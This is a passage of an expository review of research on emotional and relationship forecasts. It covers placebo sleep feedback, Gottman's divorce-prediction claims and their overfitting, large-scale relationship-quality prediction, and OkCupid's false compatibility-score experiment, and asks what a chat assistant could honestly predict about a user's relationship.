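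In the last study, 201 people made the box choice five times and saw the result after each round. The AI always predicted "only Box B" for half of them and "both boxes" for the other half. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. The starting figure is uninformative, because two equal groups that behave alike but receive opposite predictions will always average 50%. Most of the increase came from the "both boxes" group, where fewer and fewer people took only Box B.

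But that prediction also left Box B empty every time. Anyone who took only that box earned nothing, which was a good reason to switch whatever they thought of the AI. The prediction may therefore have come true because of the payoffs rather than because people believed it. An assistant that tells a user she will feel relieved after leaving her boyfriend has no such control over what she gets from leaving. Surprisingly, 30.6% of this group still took only Box B in the final round, twice the share who had done so with the random generator in the second study.

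### Do people feel what they expect to feel?

In 1989, Timothy Wilson and three colleagues proposed that people partly infer how much they like something from how much they expected to like it. *When the expectations from a message will not be realized* (Handley, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) reviews later research and reports that people commonly judge an experience in line with their expectations, and may even do so by default.

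Handley and colleagues' own experiments show how easily this can fail. They gave students a drink of orange juice and flat tonic water and told them it was simulated alcohol. Before drinking it, the students read that it put people in either a mostly pleasant or a mostly unpleasant mood. Those given the favourable version read, for example, that 90% of drinkers reported elation. The students then spent ten minutes writing to a friend about something that had frustrated them, which was meant to put them in a bad mood they could blame on the drink. In a second experiment, students wrote about something happy instead.

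Before tasting the drink, the students expected it to affect them as the message had described. Afterwards, students who doubted that people tend to feel the moods they expect to feel rated the drink's effect in line with the message, but the message made no significant difference to the ratings of students who believed this. Handley and colleagues think these students suspected that their expectations were influencing them and corrected for it.

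If that is right, an assistant could weaken the effect of its own forecast by warning users that forecasts can influence feelings. But the evidence for this is thin. The experiments had only 21 and 47 participants, and in the first, the difference between believers and doubters was not quite statistically significant. The researchers also measured the students' beliefs instead of changing them, so some other difference between the two groups could explain the result.

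Neither experiment shows that the message changed anyone's mood. The students rated how the drink had made them feel, and if the letter caused most of their mood, the message may have changed only how much of it they attributed to the drink. This explanation fits a result from the second experiment, where the message had no effect on students who heard a loud conversation while they drank and answered the questions. Perhaps the message normally influenced students as they worked out their answers, and the noise prevented that. But the noise could also have distracted them from the drink.

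### When the experience doesn't match

Psychologists call it assimilation when a feeling or rating moves towards the expectation, and contrast when it moves away. Assimilation tends to make an emotional forecast come true, while contrast tends to make it wrong.

In 1999, Andrew Geers and Daniel Lassiter reported evidence that expectations can move people's feelings either toward what they expected or away from it. According to Handley and colleagues, Geers and Lassiter's research indicates that the direction depends on whether people notice a gap between what they expected and what they experience. Someone who expects a wonderful party and doesn't examine it too closely will probably have a good time. If she notices that the room is half empty, she may enjoy the party less than she would have with no expectations.

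Zellner, Strickhouser and Tornow report in *Disconfirmed hedonic expectations produce perceptual contrast, not assimilation* that people's ratings tend to move towards an expectation set by labels, advertising or other information, but away from one formed by trying other samples first. They also produced both effects with verbal labels alone, while keeping the gap between expectation and experience the same size. How certain people were of what they expected seemed to be one factor that determined the direction. An assistant's forecast is a kind of label, so it would seem more likely to pull people's feelings towards it, but its wording might decide the direction of the effect as well as its strength.

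People also have far more time to notice a gap between an emotional forecast and what they feel when the forecast is about a relationship. A drink is finished in a minute, but a woman who expects relief after a breakup can check for it every morning for three months. The gap is harder to notice with a vague forecast, such as "you'll feel better eventually", than with a promise of relief "within a few weeks".

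### Being told how you feel now

Some of the clearest evidence that technology can influence how people describe their feelings comes from telling people how they feel now, rather than how they will feel. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) studied 64 people using a sensor of electrodermal activity, the skin's ability to conduct electricity, which rises when people sweat. It presented this kind of signal as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or with no interpretation.

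The system's interpretation significantly influenced which emotions participants thought they were feeling. Participants described ways of testing whether the system was right but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed it had information about their emotions that they lacked. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected automatic stress and emotion trackers to measure their feelings objectively.

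It probably helped that sweating accompanies both excitement and stress, so either label could seem right. The woman's mixed feelings after the breakup are just as ambiguous, so "relief" could seem right too. But a chat assistant usually has no sensor, so she has less reason to think it can detect something she can't.

As in the drink experiments, the main evidence was self-reports. The skin signal rises with either emotion, so it doesn't show whether "stressed" made people feel worse or only gave them a word for how they already felt.

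### False feedback about sleep

Feedback about last night's sleep comes closer to a forecast, because most people believe that a bad night leads to a bad day. In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) taught students that adults normally spend 20 to 25% of their sleep in the REM stage, and that people who get less tend to do worse on tests of learning and memory. An experimenter then attached sensors to each student, pretended to calculate their REM percentage for the previous night, and told them it was either 16.2% or 28.7%. The lesson and the figure together amounted to a forecast of how the student would do on the test that followed.

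In the test, students listened to a series of numbers and kept adding the latest two. In the first experiment, with 50 students, those given the low figure averaged 22 correct answers out of 50, and those given the high figure averaged 35. How well the students thought they had slept made no difference to their scores.

However, the experimenter knew which figure each student had received and could have influenced the results without meaning to. The second experiment therefore used a tester who didn't know. It also added three tests. The table gives the average scores.

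| Test | 16.2% REM | 28.7% REM | Published norm | Significant effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 26.2 | 32.2 | 36.0 | Yes |
| Listing words that begin with a given letter | 43.9 | 51.0 | 43.5 | Yes |
| Matching numbers to symbols | 59.8 | 64.2 | 61.9 | No |
| Repeating strings of digits | 7.1 | 7.3 | 6.0 | No |

Draganich and Erdal had expected an effect on matching symbols but not on repeating digits, because lack of sleep rarely affects digit repetition. The effect on adding numbers appeared again but was much weaker. The false figure accounted for about 53% of the variation in scores in the first experiment and 14% in the second. The first experimenter's knowledge may have inflated the earlier result, but the difference could also be due to chance because the samples were small.

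It isn't clear whether the bad news lowered scores or the good news raised them. The second experiment included two groups of students who received no false figure. They would have been the natural comparison, but Draganich and Erdal compared the average scores with published norms instead. By that standard, bad news lowered students' scores in addition, and good news raised their scores in listing words.

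Test scores have an advantage over ratings because students can't improve at mental arithmetic just by relabelling a feeling. But the scores don't show that anyone felt tired. Draganich and Erdal suggest that bad news may have made students more anxious or less motivated, either of which could lower a score. A belief about sleep also can't replace sleep. PsyPost's *Think positively about sleep by all means* points out that sleep loss affects stress hormones, metabolism and immunity too.

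*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) measured both feelings and performance. Sixty-three people with insomnia wore a watch that gave them false feedback when they got up. For 31 of them, the feedback was that they had slept well, and for 32, that they had slept poorly. By evening, the group with poor feedback reported feeling less alert than the other group, by 0.79 standard deviations, and sleepier or more fatigued, by 0.55. The groups' scores on a vigilance test differed by only 0.12 standard deviations, which was not significant, but with groups this small the true difference could be as large as about 0.6.

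People also reported on the watch how they felt at noon and at three in the afternoon. Positive mood rose more during the morning in the group given good feedback. Answers spread over a day are better evidence of a changed feeling than one rating given right after the feedback, since people have time to forget what they are supposed to feel. But someone told they slept badly may keep taking each yawn as proof. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it doesn't show whether good feedback helped, bad feedback hurt, or both.

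*Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia* (2005), an earlier experiment with insomnia patients, also found effects on behavior. After negative feedback about their sleep, patients had more negative thoughts, felt sleepier, watched more for signs of poor sleep, and took more precautions against its effects. Measurements of their movement showed no difference in how they had slept. Precautions like these could help a false forecast come true. For example, a person who cancels dinner because she expects to be exhausted may well have a worse evening.

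Healthy sleepers may be less susceptible. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022), 54 people without known sleep problems kept a sleep diary for a week, then each received an invented score by email. Some received 92 out of 100 with a smiling face, and others 22 out of 100 with an unhappy one. Over the following week, the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they slept, how anxious they were, or how active their minds were before sleep.

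Robson and colleagues measured sleep itself and didn't ask about tiredness during the day, so their result isn't a failed replication of the insomnia experiments. They also sent only one score and got complete data from just 46 people. The participants may not have been especially good sleepers, since they averaged 9.3 on a standard sleep questionnaire, where clinicians usually take anything above 5 as a sign of poor sleep. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every discouraging number does harm. A single bad score from an unfamiliar algorithm may not matter much to most people.

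### Forecasts people make for themselves

People also make predictions about themselves, and these can change what they do. In an experiment the psychologist Steven Sherman described in 1980, researchers asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. Nearly half said they would. When someone later asked for their help, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not.

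If only 4% would normally have agreed, the predictions were too high by more than 40 percentage points. But making the predictions changed people's behaviour so much that the error shrank to about 17 points. Anyone who compared only the predictions with the outcomes would have thought that these people could predict their own behaviour fairly well.

The same thing could make people look better at predicting their moods. Suppose a user of a mood app forecasts how she will feel each day, and researchers measure how much better she feels on days when her forecast is one point higher. In a simple linear model, that slope has two parts:

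*β* = *φ* + *c*

Here *φ* is foresight, or how much better those days would have been without the forecast, and *c* is how much the forecast itself changes her mood. In the Australian diary study by Moeck and colleagues, *β* was about 0.26 for positive feelings during the next day. If *c* were 0.10, the remaining 0.16 would be foresight, but the study had no comparison group to separate the two.

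Adding a group that made no forecasts might not reveal whether forecasts affect mood. If hopeful forecasts improve some people's moods and gloomy ones worsen others', the effects could cancel out and leave both groups with the same average mood. To detect these effects, researchers would have to influence the content of the forecasts, for example by giving people randomly chosen ones.

The value of *c* may also be smaller for feelings than Sherman's result might suggest. People can decide to volunteer, and may be embarrassed to refuse after saying they would. They can't decide to feel relieved in the same way, and can only act in ways that make relief more likely.

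### Testing an assistant's forecast

None of the experiments above had a chat assistant tell people how they would feel and then measured how they felt. The dating site OkCupid has shown people false compatibility scores, and the mood app EmotiCal has shown users forecasts of their own moods, but neither is a chat assistant.

A direct test could randomly assign people to one of three versions of a conversation about an upcoming event. The assistant would forecast that they will feel good about the event, forecast that they will feel bad about it, or make no forecast. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the forecast had any effect, and comparing each with the third would show whether the positive forecast helped or the negative one hurt. It would be wrong to tell randomly chosen people that they will regret a breakup, so researchers would have to start with something minor, such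 as a presentation or a dinner with relatives.

To test whether a forecast changes how people feel and not just what they report, researchers could ask people about their mood at random moments, without mentioning the event or the forecast. They could also record what people did, and ask friends who hadn't seen the conversation how the person seemed.

The trial would probably need to be much larger than the sleep experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on sleepiness (0.55 standard deviations), researchers need about 50 people in each group. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, they need about 400. One sentence in a conversation could easily have an effect that small, since people have less reason to trust it than a device that has apparently measured their sleep all night.

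## How far can the future of a relationship be predicted?

The woman could also have asked, "Will we last?" The answer depends on two people, and she can speak for only one of them. Researchers know a good deal about which kinds of couples are more likely to separate, but they are much worse at predicting whether a particular couple will. They can hardly predict at all whose relationship will improve or deteriorate. The psychologist John Gottman is famous for reporting much better results, but most people misunderstand his accuracy figures.

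### What Gottman's laboratory did

Gottman and colleagues at the University of Washington filmed married couples discussing a disagreement, usually for 15 minutes. The researchers coded each spouse's behaviour for signs such as criticism, defensiveness and contempt, and measured physical reactions such as heart rate. Years later, they checked which couples had divorced. For a 1992 study, described by Rowcliffe in *151 Marital Predictions*, they also interviewed couples about the history of their relationship and contacted them again after three years.

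How an argument began seemed to matter a great deal. The University of Washington (1999) reported that newlyweds in stable marriages showed more positive and less negative emotion from the start of an argument. In couples who later divorced, the wife usually opened by attacking her husband's character ("You're lazy and never do anything around the house") instead of making a specific complaint ("You didn't take out the trash last night").

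Gottman became famous for the reported accuracy of his predictions. The 1992 study reported 93.6%, and *Predicting Marital Happiness and Stability from Newlywed Interactions* (Gottman, Coan and colleagues, 1998) reported 83%. Gottman has also written that he can make a prediction after listening to a couple for five minutes, with an average accuracy of 91% over three studies. *Predicting Which Marriages Will Fail* (Joseph, 2002) describes later work in which he and Robert Levenson of Berkeley claimed they could predict when a couple would divorce as well as whether they would.

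### A formula made after the divorces

In Slate's *Can Dr. John Gottman Really Predict the Success of a Marriage*, the journalist Laurie Abraham reports that in the 1998 study, Gottman already knew which of 57 couples had divorced. He then had a computer find the equation that best separated them from the others, using their behaviour on the tapes. Abraham had assumed that he sorted the couples into groups first and waited to see who divorced. The 83% measures how well the equation fitted the couples it came from.

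Any small group of couples has accidental patterns. If three of the divorced husbands happened to fold their arms, an equation that can use folded arms will give them weight, and will then predict less accurately for the next 57 couples. The blog Slate Star Codex illustrates this with a rule that matches every US presidential election since 1932 to the result of a Washington Redskins home game. The rule needs two odd exceptions to cover the elections it would otherwise get wrong, and its fit to past elections is not a good reason to trust it for future ones.

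Richard Heyman and Amy Smith Slep showed how large the problem can be in *The Hazards of Predicting Divorce Without Crossvalidation* (2001). According to Slate Star Codex, they fitted a formula to basic facts about couples, such as education and employment, without watching them argue. It classified about 90% of the couples correctly, which matched Gottman's accuracy. When they applied it to couples it had not been fitted to, accuracy fell to about 70%.

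Their data didn't include divorces, so they predicted low scores on a measure of marital stability instead. This means we can't use the 20-point drop to estimate how far Gottman's accuracy would fall. But the drop does show that a formula can be 90% accurate on the original couples and still be much less useful than it seems.

The Gottman Institute replies in its *Research FAQ* that six of Gottman's seven studies were true predictions because each began with a hypothesis about which factors lead to divorce. But researchers who choose the factors in advance must still decide how much weight to give each one and where to draw the line between "will divorce" and "won't". If they decide after seeing the outcomes, they can still fit the model to chance patterns in the data. The institute also cites Gottman and Levenson's 2002 work in support. The abstract of *A two-factor model for predicting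 when a couple will divorce* (2002) describes the model as "post hoc" and puts the word "predict" in quotation marks. The model is based on 79 couples, 21 of whom divorced.

Contempt may still be harmful. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* acknowledges that few individual studies have been checked on new couples, but argues that enough findings recur across studies to justify some confidence in them. Not all of them recur, though. For *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation* (2023), Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues recorded the emotions of 101 couples during one negative and one positive conversation. Two years later, 17 couples had broken up, and only emotions in the positive conversation predicted which ones. The study was exploratory and included few breakups, so the finding about the positive conversation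 needs to be checked on new couples, as Gottman's equations do.

### How many of the alarms would be false?

Even an honest 90% can mean little. To show that luck can't explain Gottman's success with newlyweds, the Gottman Institute compares the couples to an urn with 130 white balls for lasting marriages and 17 red ones for divorces. Someone picking blindly would almost never sort 90% of them correctly. But someone who called every ball white would be right 130 times out of 147, or 88% of the time, without looking at a single couple. (The 1998 abstract gives 130 couples in all, which would make it 87%.)

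A useful formula therefore has to be right more often than the forecast that nobody will divorce. Compared with that forecast, it gains one correct answer for each divorce it predicts and loses one for each lasting marriage it wrongly predicts will end. The statistician William Briggs points out in *Gladwell, Gottman, and Abraham on Predicting Divorce* that it must make more correct predictions of divorce than false ones. Using a divorce rate of 16%, at which "nobody divorces" is right 84% of the time, he concludes that Gottman's formula, which was 83% accurate, was worse than no formula.

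That may be too harsh. If all 17 divorces were among the 57 couples in Abraham's account, then 30% of them had divorced, and predicting that nobody would divorce would have been right only 70% of the time. The equation would have beaten that easily. But it would also have been built on a group with far more divorces than newlyweds usually have, so it would wrongly predict divorce more often when used on ordinary couples.

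Suppose a formula correctly classifies 90% of the couples who will divorce and 90% of those who won't, and that 16% of couples divorce during the period in question. Out of 1,000 couples, 160 will divorce, and the formula labels 144 of them "will divorce". It also gives that label to 84 of the 840 couples who will stay married. So 228 couples get the bad news, and for 84 of them it is wrong. In general, if *a* is the accuracy for both kinds of couple and *d* is the divorce rate, the share of labelled couples who really divorce is

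*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)).

The table gives this share for three divorce rates. Fortune puts the lifetime divorce rate for first marriages at about 40%, and *Predicting Divorce Prospect Using Ensemble Learning* gives 16.9 divorces per 1,000 married women, roughly the risk in a single year. The last column uses 70%, the overall accuracy of Heyman and Slep's formula on new couples.

| Couples who divorce | Labelled couples who divorce, if accuracy is 90% | Labelled couples who divorce, if accuracy is 70% |
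|---|---|---|
| 40% (lifetime) | 86% | 61% |
| 16% (Briggs's example) | 63% | 31% |
| 1.7% (one year) | 13% | 4% |

How accurately a breakup can be predicted depends heavily on the time period. The same evidence can make "you'll divorce eventually" a fair bet and "you'll divorce this year" wrong at least 87% of the time. An assistant that says "you two won't be together by summer" is making the second, harder kind of prediction.

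Some machine-learning studies report even higher accuracy than Gottman. *Predicting Divorce Prospect Using Ensemble Learning* reports 100% accuracy from a questionnaire, along with precision and recall of about 97%. These figures can't all describe the same test, since a model with 100% accuracy would also have 100% precision and recall. One dataset built on Gottman's ideas contains 84 divorced and 86 married participants. People who have already divorced describe their marriage with the divorce in mind, so a model that tells the two groups apart is identifying past divorces rather than predicting future ones. The groups are also almost equal in size, so the model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy in a population where far fewer couples divorce.

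*Divorce prediction using machine learning algorithms in Ha'il region, KSA* reports 80% to 92% accuracy in Saudi Arabia and suggests that government ministries could use the questionnaire for screening. But at the rates in the table, most of the flags in any one year would be false alarms.

### What 43 datasets could predict

*Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) is the largest attempt to find out how predictable relationships are. Its 86 researchers pooled 43 datasets covering 11,196 couples. The original studies had followed the couples for 14 months on average, and both partners had filled in questionnaires. The researchers analysed the data with random forests, a method that builds thousands of decision trees from random subsets of people and questions. The method then tests each tree on people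 it wasn't built from, which is the check Abraham found missing from Gottman's work.

The outcome to be predicted was satisfaction with the relationship rather than separation. People's own judgements about the relationship explained 45% of the variation in how satisfied they were at the start of the study. Personal characteristics, such as age, depression and personality, explained 19%. The most reliable predictors were how committed people thought their partner was, how much they appreciated their partner, sexual satisfaction, how satisfied they thought their partner was, and conflict. Whether couples had children, lived together, or were married rather than dating mattered little.

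The 45% partly reflects how similar the questions are. Someone who agrees with "I feel very lucky to have my partner in my life", an item on appreciation, has come close to saying she is satisfied. Joel and colleagues had already left out trust, intimacy, love and passion for this reason. In *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) have since found that a single general factor captures most of the variation across 34 common relationship measures, which suggests that they largely measure the same thing, whether the relationship is good.

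For the future, the numbers were much lower. The same judgements explained up to 18% of the variation in satisfaction at the end of each study, and no combination of answers explained more than 5% of the change in between. A percentage of variation is hard to picture, but it translates into the size of the typical error. Compared with guessing that everyone is average, a model that explains a share *R*² of the variation makes the typical error smaller by

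1 − √(1 − *R*²).

That gives a reduction of 26% for satisfaction now, 9% for satisfaction at the end and under 3% for change. Later satisfaction can be predicted modestly well, probably mostly because people who are happy with their partner tend to stay fairly happy. If so, telling someone they'll still be unhappy in a year mostly restates that they're unhappy now.

Joel and colleagues suggest that change depends on later developments, such as stressful events or a new baby. Nearly all their measures of the relationship were rating scales, which may have missed early signs of change. All the couples came from Western countries, but more than half were from a single programme that deliberately recruited many low-income couples, so the results are less likely to hold only for well-off students.

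Earlier reviews found that people's judgements of their relationship predict divorce and breakups, but the results for predicting changes in satisfaction are poor. A questionnaire can therefore identify a couple who are already struggling much better than it can identify a happy couple who will be struggling next year.

### Before two people have met

Dating sites attempt something harder, because there is no relationship yet to ask about. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is romantic desire predictable?*, tested this with two speed-dating studies. Single people completed more than 100 measures of their traits and preferences, then met one another and rated their interest. How much person *i* desires person *j* can be split into parts:

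desire = average + *aᵢ* + *pⱼ* + *rᵢⱼ*

Here *aᵢ* is how much *i* tends to desire others, *pⱼ* is how much others tend to desire *j*, and *rᵢⱼ* is the remaining attraction specific to that pair. The models could partly predict the first two, but no combination of traits and preferences let them predict *rᵢⱼ*.

Only *rᵢⱼ* represents compatibility. A site could predict fairly well who gets replies just by knowing who is popular, even if its compatibility percentage contained no information about the match. The studies measured attraction after a few minutes, so they can't rule out that traits reported beforehand predict which couples are happy after ten years. Joel, quoted by ScienceBlog, thinks attraction to a particular person may be impossible to predict before two people meet, because it depends partly on what happens when they do.

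### Traces people leave online

Besides questionnaires, researchers can study relationships through the behavior that websites record. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013) took about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a partner and tried to identify each partner from the user's friendship network alone.

Picking the friend with the most mutual friends identified a user's partner 24.7% of the time. That method tends to pick a colleague or classmate, since people in such groups all know one another. A partner usually knows a few people from each part of the user's life, such as a sister, a boss and an old flatmate, who don't know each other. Backstrom and Kleinberg called this dispersion and measured it by counting the pairs of mutual friends who were not linked to each other and had no other friend in common within the user's network.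 A refined version of the measure identified the partner 50.6% of the time, and 60.7% of the time for married users.

Among users listed as "in a relationship", those whose partner had a higher dispersion score were less likely to change their status to "single" over the next 60 days. This was true of relationships two to four months old and six to eight months old. Like most of the findings above, it is a difference in risk between groups. A low score may show that two people haven't become part of each other's lives yet, which could be a reason for a breakup or just a sign that the relationship was never very serious.

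The network was far less useful for predicting whether someone had a partner at all. Guessing that everyone had one was right 59.8% of the time, and adding the network features raised that only to 61.6%. Finding the most likely partner of someone known to have one is much easier than the 50.6% figure makes it look.

People's writing might also change as their relationships get worse, and an assistant that someone talks to every day could in principle notice. But studying only people whose relationships ended would not show how well such a change predicts a breakup. Researchers would also have to count the people whose writing changed in the same way during a difficult period at work and who stayed together.

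### What an assistant could say after hearing one side

Hearing only the woman's account limits the assistant's forecast of her own satisfaction less than one might expect. In the 43 datasets, adding the partner's answers to a person's own hardly improved the predictions. Hearing one side is a much greater limitation when predicting whether the couple will last, because her boyfriend can also end the relationship. One partner's judgements explained 45% of that person's current satisfaction but only about 15% of the other partner's.

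An assistant could therefore tell her that problems like hers, such as frequent arguments and doubts about his commitment, tend to go with low satisfaction, and that people in her position are more likely than others to be dissatisfied later. It should also say how uncertain that prediction is. Suppose her answers put her one standard deviation below average, lower than about 84% of people. If the answers explain 18% of the variation in later satisfaction and the scores follow a bell curve, she still has about a one in three chance of being more satisfied than average when the study ends.

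The evidence doesn't support telling her that things will get worse, or that she and her boyfriend have a 70% chance of separating. To give a percentage, the assistant would need to know how often couples like them separate over a stated period, and most of the figures above are for marriages. The relationship researcher Scott Stanley admits on his blog, Sliding vs Deciding (2015), that experts "are not good at predicting the future of a given couple". When asked about the 94%, even the Gottman Institute says only that a couple is behaving like the couples who divorced in the 1992 study. An assistant could say something similar if it also mentioned how many couples behave that way and stay together.

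A language model might predict a relationship's future better from a long conversation than researchers have from rating scales. To test this fairly, researchers would need to have the model make dated forecasts for couples whose outcomes are not yet known, and compare them with the partners' own guesses and with the forecast that every couple stays together. They would also have to hide the model's forecasts from the couples, since hearing a forecast might change the outcome.

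## Can a prediction about a relationship bring about what it predicts?

A forecast about a couple can change how either partner behaves, and the other then reacts to that change. In experiments, false beliefs about a stranger have changed how a conversation with that stranger went. Evidence from real couples is consistent with this, but most of it is correlational, so people may expect trouble because they can already see it coming. OkCupid came closest to a direct test when it showed users false compatibility scores, but the main results cover only a few messages. The best chatbot experiments tested flattering advice rather than forecasts, and found that it made people say they were less willing to make up after a conflict.

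### False beliefs about strangers

In 1977, the psychologists Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid had male students each talk on the phone for ten minutes with a woman they had never met. Before the call, they randomly gave each man a snapshot of either an attractive or an unattractive woman and falsely presented it as a picture of his partner. His partner didn't know about the snapshot.

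The researchers recorded the two voices separately. Judges who heard only the woman, and didn't know which picture the man had seen, rated her as friendlier and more sociable if he believed she was attractive. Other judges, who heard only the men, rated those who expected an attractive partner as more outgoing and humorous. The likely explanation is that the men were warmer to women they thought were attractive, and the women responded in kind.

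The women fulfilled the expectation without hearing it. A boyfriend could likewise fulfil a forecast he has never heard, by reacting to a girlfriend who has become colder or warmer since she read it.

Rebecca Curtis and Kim Miller (1986) tested something closer to a forecast about a relationship. They led some students to believe that a person they had just met liked them, and others that the person disliked them. Students who thought they were liked revealed more about themselves, disagreed less and spoke in a warmer tone. Their partners, who didn't know what the students believed, ended up liking them more.

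Both experiments assigned the beliefs at random, so the beliefs must have caused the differences. However, the beliefs may have affected more than people's expectations. A man who thinks he is talking to an attractive woman may try harder because he wants her to like him. *Reacting to nonverbal expressions of liking* describes an experiment that separately varied whether 96 adults expected a stranger to like or dislike them and which of the two they wanted. The participants behaved warmly when they wanted to be liked. If the same is true of couples, telling a woman "he'll come round if you're patient" may have little effect when she no longer wants him to.

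Strangers are also easier to influence than partners. A man on the phone has only a photograph and a voice to judge by, while the woman who asked about her boyfriend has four years of evidence about him. In later experiments of this kind, most people came to behave as the other person expected, but some resisted.

### Expectations in real couples

Researchers can't ethically convince randomly chosen people that their partners are about to reject them, so they study people who already expect it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy in Close Relationships* (1998), Downey, Freitas and colleagues proposed that people who expect rejection behave in ways that provoke it. They tested this on dating couples, first with daily diaries and then by watching them discuss a conflict in a laboratory.

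In the diary study, Downey and colleagues found that relationships were more likely to end if one partner was highly sensitive to rejection. After a conflict, the partners of highly sensitive women were also more rejecting than the partners of other women. The laboratory study suggested a reason. Highly sensitive women behaved more negatively during the discussion, which helped explain their partners' reactions afterwards. The researchers didn't find the same process for highly sensitive men, whose relationships also ended more often. Something else must explain those breakups, and it might also explain some of the women's.

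Marisa Cohen, a family therapist writing in *Psychology Today*, notes that the study didn't examine how the relationships ended. A woman who expected rejection might have left first to avoid it. In that case, the forecast "you two won't last" could still be self-fulfilling, but "he'll leave you" would be wrong. Cohen nevertheless concludes that expectations of rejection led to the end of the relationships. The study can't show this, because the researchers didn't assign the expectations. A woman whose boyfriend is losing interest has good reason to expect rejection, and he may leave regardless of what she expects.

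Hopeful expectations raise the same problem. Murray and colleagues (1996), in *The Self-Fulfilling Nature of Positive Illusions in Romantic Relationships*, questioned both members of dating couples three times in a year. Couples who idealized each other most were the most likely to stay together, even if they had conflicts and doubts. People who idealized each other more at the start also reported larger increases in satisfaction. They came to see themselves more as their partners saw them, which is hard to explain if idealizing has no effect.

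But this study was also correlational. Researchers in this line of work usually judge whether a view of a partner is too rosy by comparing it with how the partner sees himself. A woman who rates her boyfriend as kinder than he rates himself therefore counts as idealizing him. But she may be right about a modest man, in which case her "illusion" is a good forecast.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing how secure people feel. In *Rewriting the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Social Rejection*, a 15-minute self-affirmation exercise made insecure people feel more secure in their relationships. Experimenters also rated their social behaviour as better, up to four weeks later. This supports the part of Downey's account in which insecurity affects behaviour. However, the study tested self-affirmation rather than a forecast, and it doesn't show that anyone's partner became less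 rejecting.

### OkCupid's false match scores

OkCupid users answer questions about themselves, say what they would like a partner to answer, and rate how much each question matters. Malysz (2016), in *OKCupid*, explains how the site turns this into a match percentage. A question earns no points if the user calls it irrelevant, 10 if it is somewhat important and 250 if it is mandatory. The site works out what share of the available points each person's answers earn from the other, then combines the two shares:

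match = √(*a* × *b*)

If his answers earn 80% of her points and hers earn 45% of his, the match is 60%. The site also lowers the score if the two have answered few of the same questions.

The site's co-founder, Christian Rudder, reported that this score correlated with how many messages people exchanged and whether they shared contact details, but he wondered whether it worked only because users believed it. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) describes how the site tested this by telling pairs with a true score of 30% that they were a 90% match. It later told good matches that they were bad ones. *Does Homogamy Matter* (Wade, 2014) adds that the full test covered pairs with true scores of 30%, 60% and 90%, and that the site displayed one of these three scores at random, so the displayed score was wrong two-thirds of the time.

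The table shows how often a first message led to a conversation, which OkCupid counted as an exchange of four messages. Malysz gives the figures for poor matches, Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* gives both figures for pairs with false scores, and Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures* gives the 20%.

| True match | Site displayed 30% | Site displayed 90% |
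|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Showing poor matches a falsely high compatibility score raised their chance of having a conversation by about 7 percentage points, to 17%. Showing good matches a falsely low score lowered theirs by 4 points, to 16%. Because the two rates were nearly equal, Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

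Neither Rudder's text nor the press reports give sample sizes, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of this could be chance. A large dating site could easily collect the 370 or so first messages per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 17%. Detecting a difference between 16% and 17% with the same probability would take more than 21,000 per group. The claim that displayed scores matter is therefore much safer than any claim about whether a false 90% is more effective than a true one.

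The false score also encouraged people to write in the first place. According to Malysz, the chance that a user would send a first message to a poor match rose from 14.2% to 16.9% when the site displayed 90%. Multiplying the two stages together gives the chance that a pair would get as far as a conversation:

Displayed 30%: 0.142 × 0.10 ≈ 1.4%

Displayed 90%: 0.169 × 0.17 ≈ 2.9%

By this measure, the false score doubled the number of conversations between poor matches. Most of the increase came after the first message, when people also had a profile and a reply to judge by.

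It is less clear whether the users liked each other more, as Rudder suggests they did. A high score could make someone persist with a dull conversation. One commenter on the post said she had spent two hours at a time on dates with matches above 90% who bored her, because the score made her hope the date would improve. This is only one person's account, but it shows how people could exchange four messages without much attraction.

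The test also differs from the phone experiment because the site apparently gave the false score to both people, so each could have responded directly to the number rather than to the other's behaviour. It also measured whether people exchanged four messages, not whether they formed a relationship. Rudder reports a similar but noisier pattern for exchanges of contact details, and gives no figures for dates or for couples still together a year later.

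### Do expectations cause outcomes or only match them?

The psychologist Lee Jussim argues that researchers have greatly exaggerated the power of self-fulfilling prophecies. He accepts that they happen, but says they are usually weak and that people often perceive one another quite accurately. In his view, expectations match outcomes mainly because they are based on evidence about the people involved. Most of the research is on teachers' expectations, and Jussim puts their typical effect at a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2, which would explain only 1% to 4% of the variation in how pupils do.

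The laboratory experiments can't settle this, because the researchers deliberately gave people false expectations. The experiments show that a false belief can change someone's behaviour, but not how often people hold false beliefs about partners they know well, or how much those beliefs matter compared with everything else in a relationship. Jussim's objection applies more strongly to Downey's and Murray's couples, who formed their own expectations and had plenty of evidence to base them on.

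OkCupid's results allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. If every user saw the true score, it would seem to predict a 10-point difference, with about 10% of first messages between 30% matches leading to a conversation, compared with 20% between 90% matches. In the table, good matches do only 3 to 6 points better than poor ones when the displayed score stays the same, and raising only the displayed score adds 4 to 7 points. Averaging each range attributes about 4.5 of the 10 points to compatibility and about 5.5 to seeing the score.

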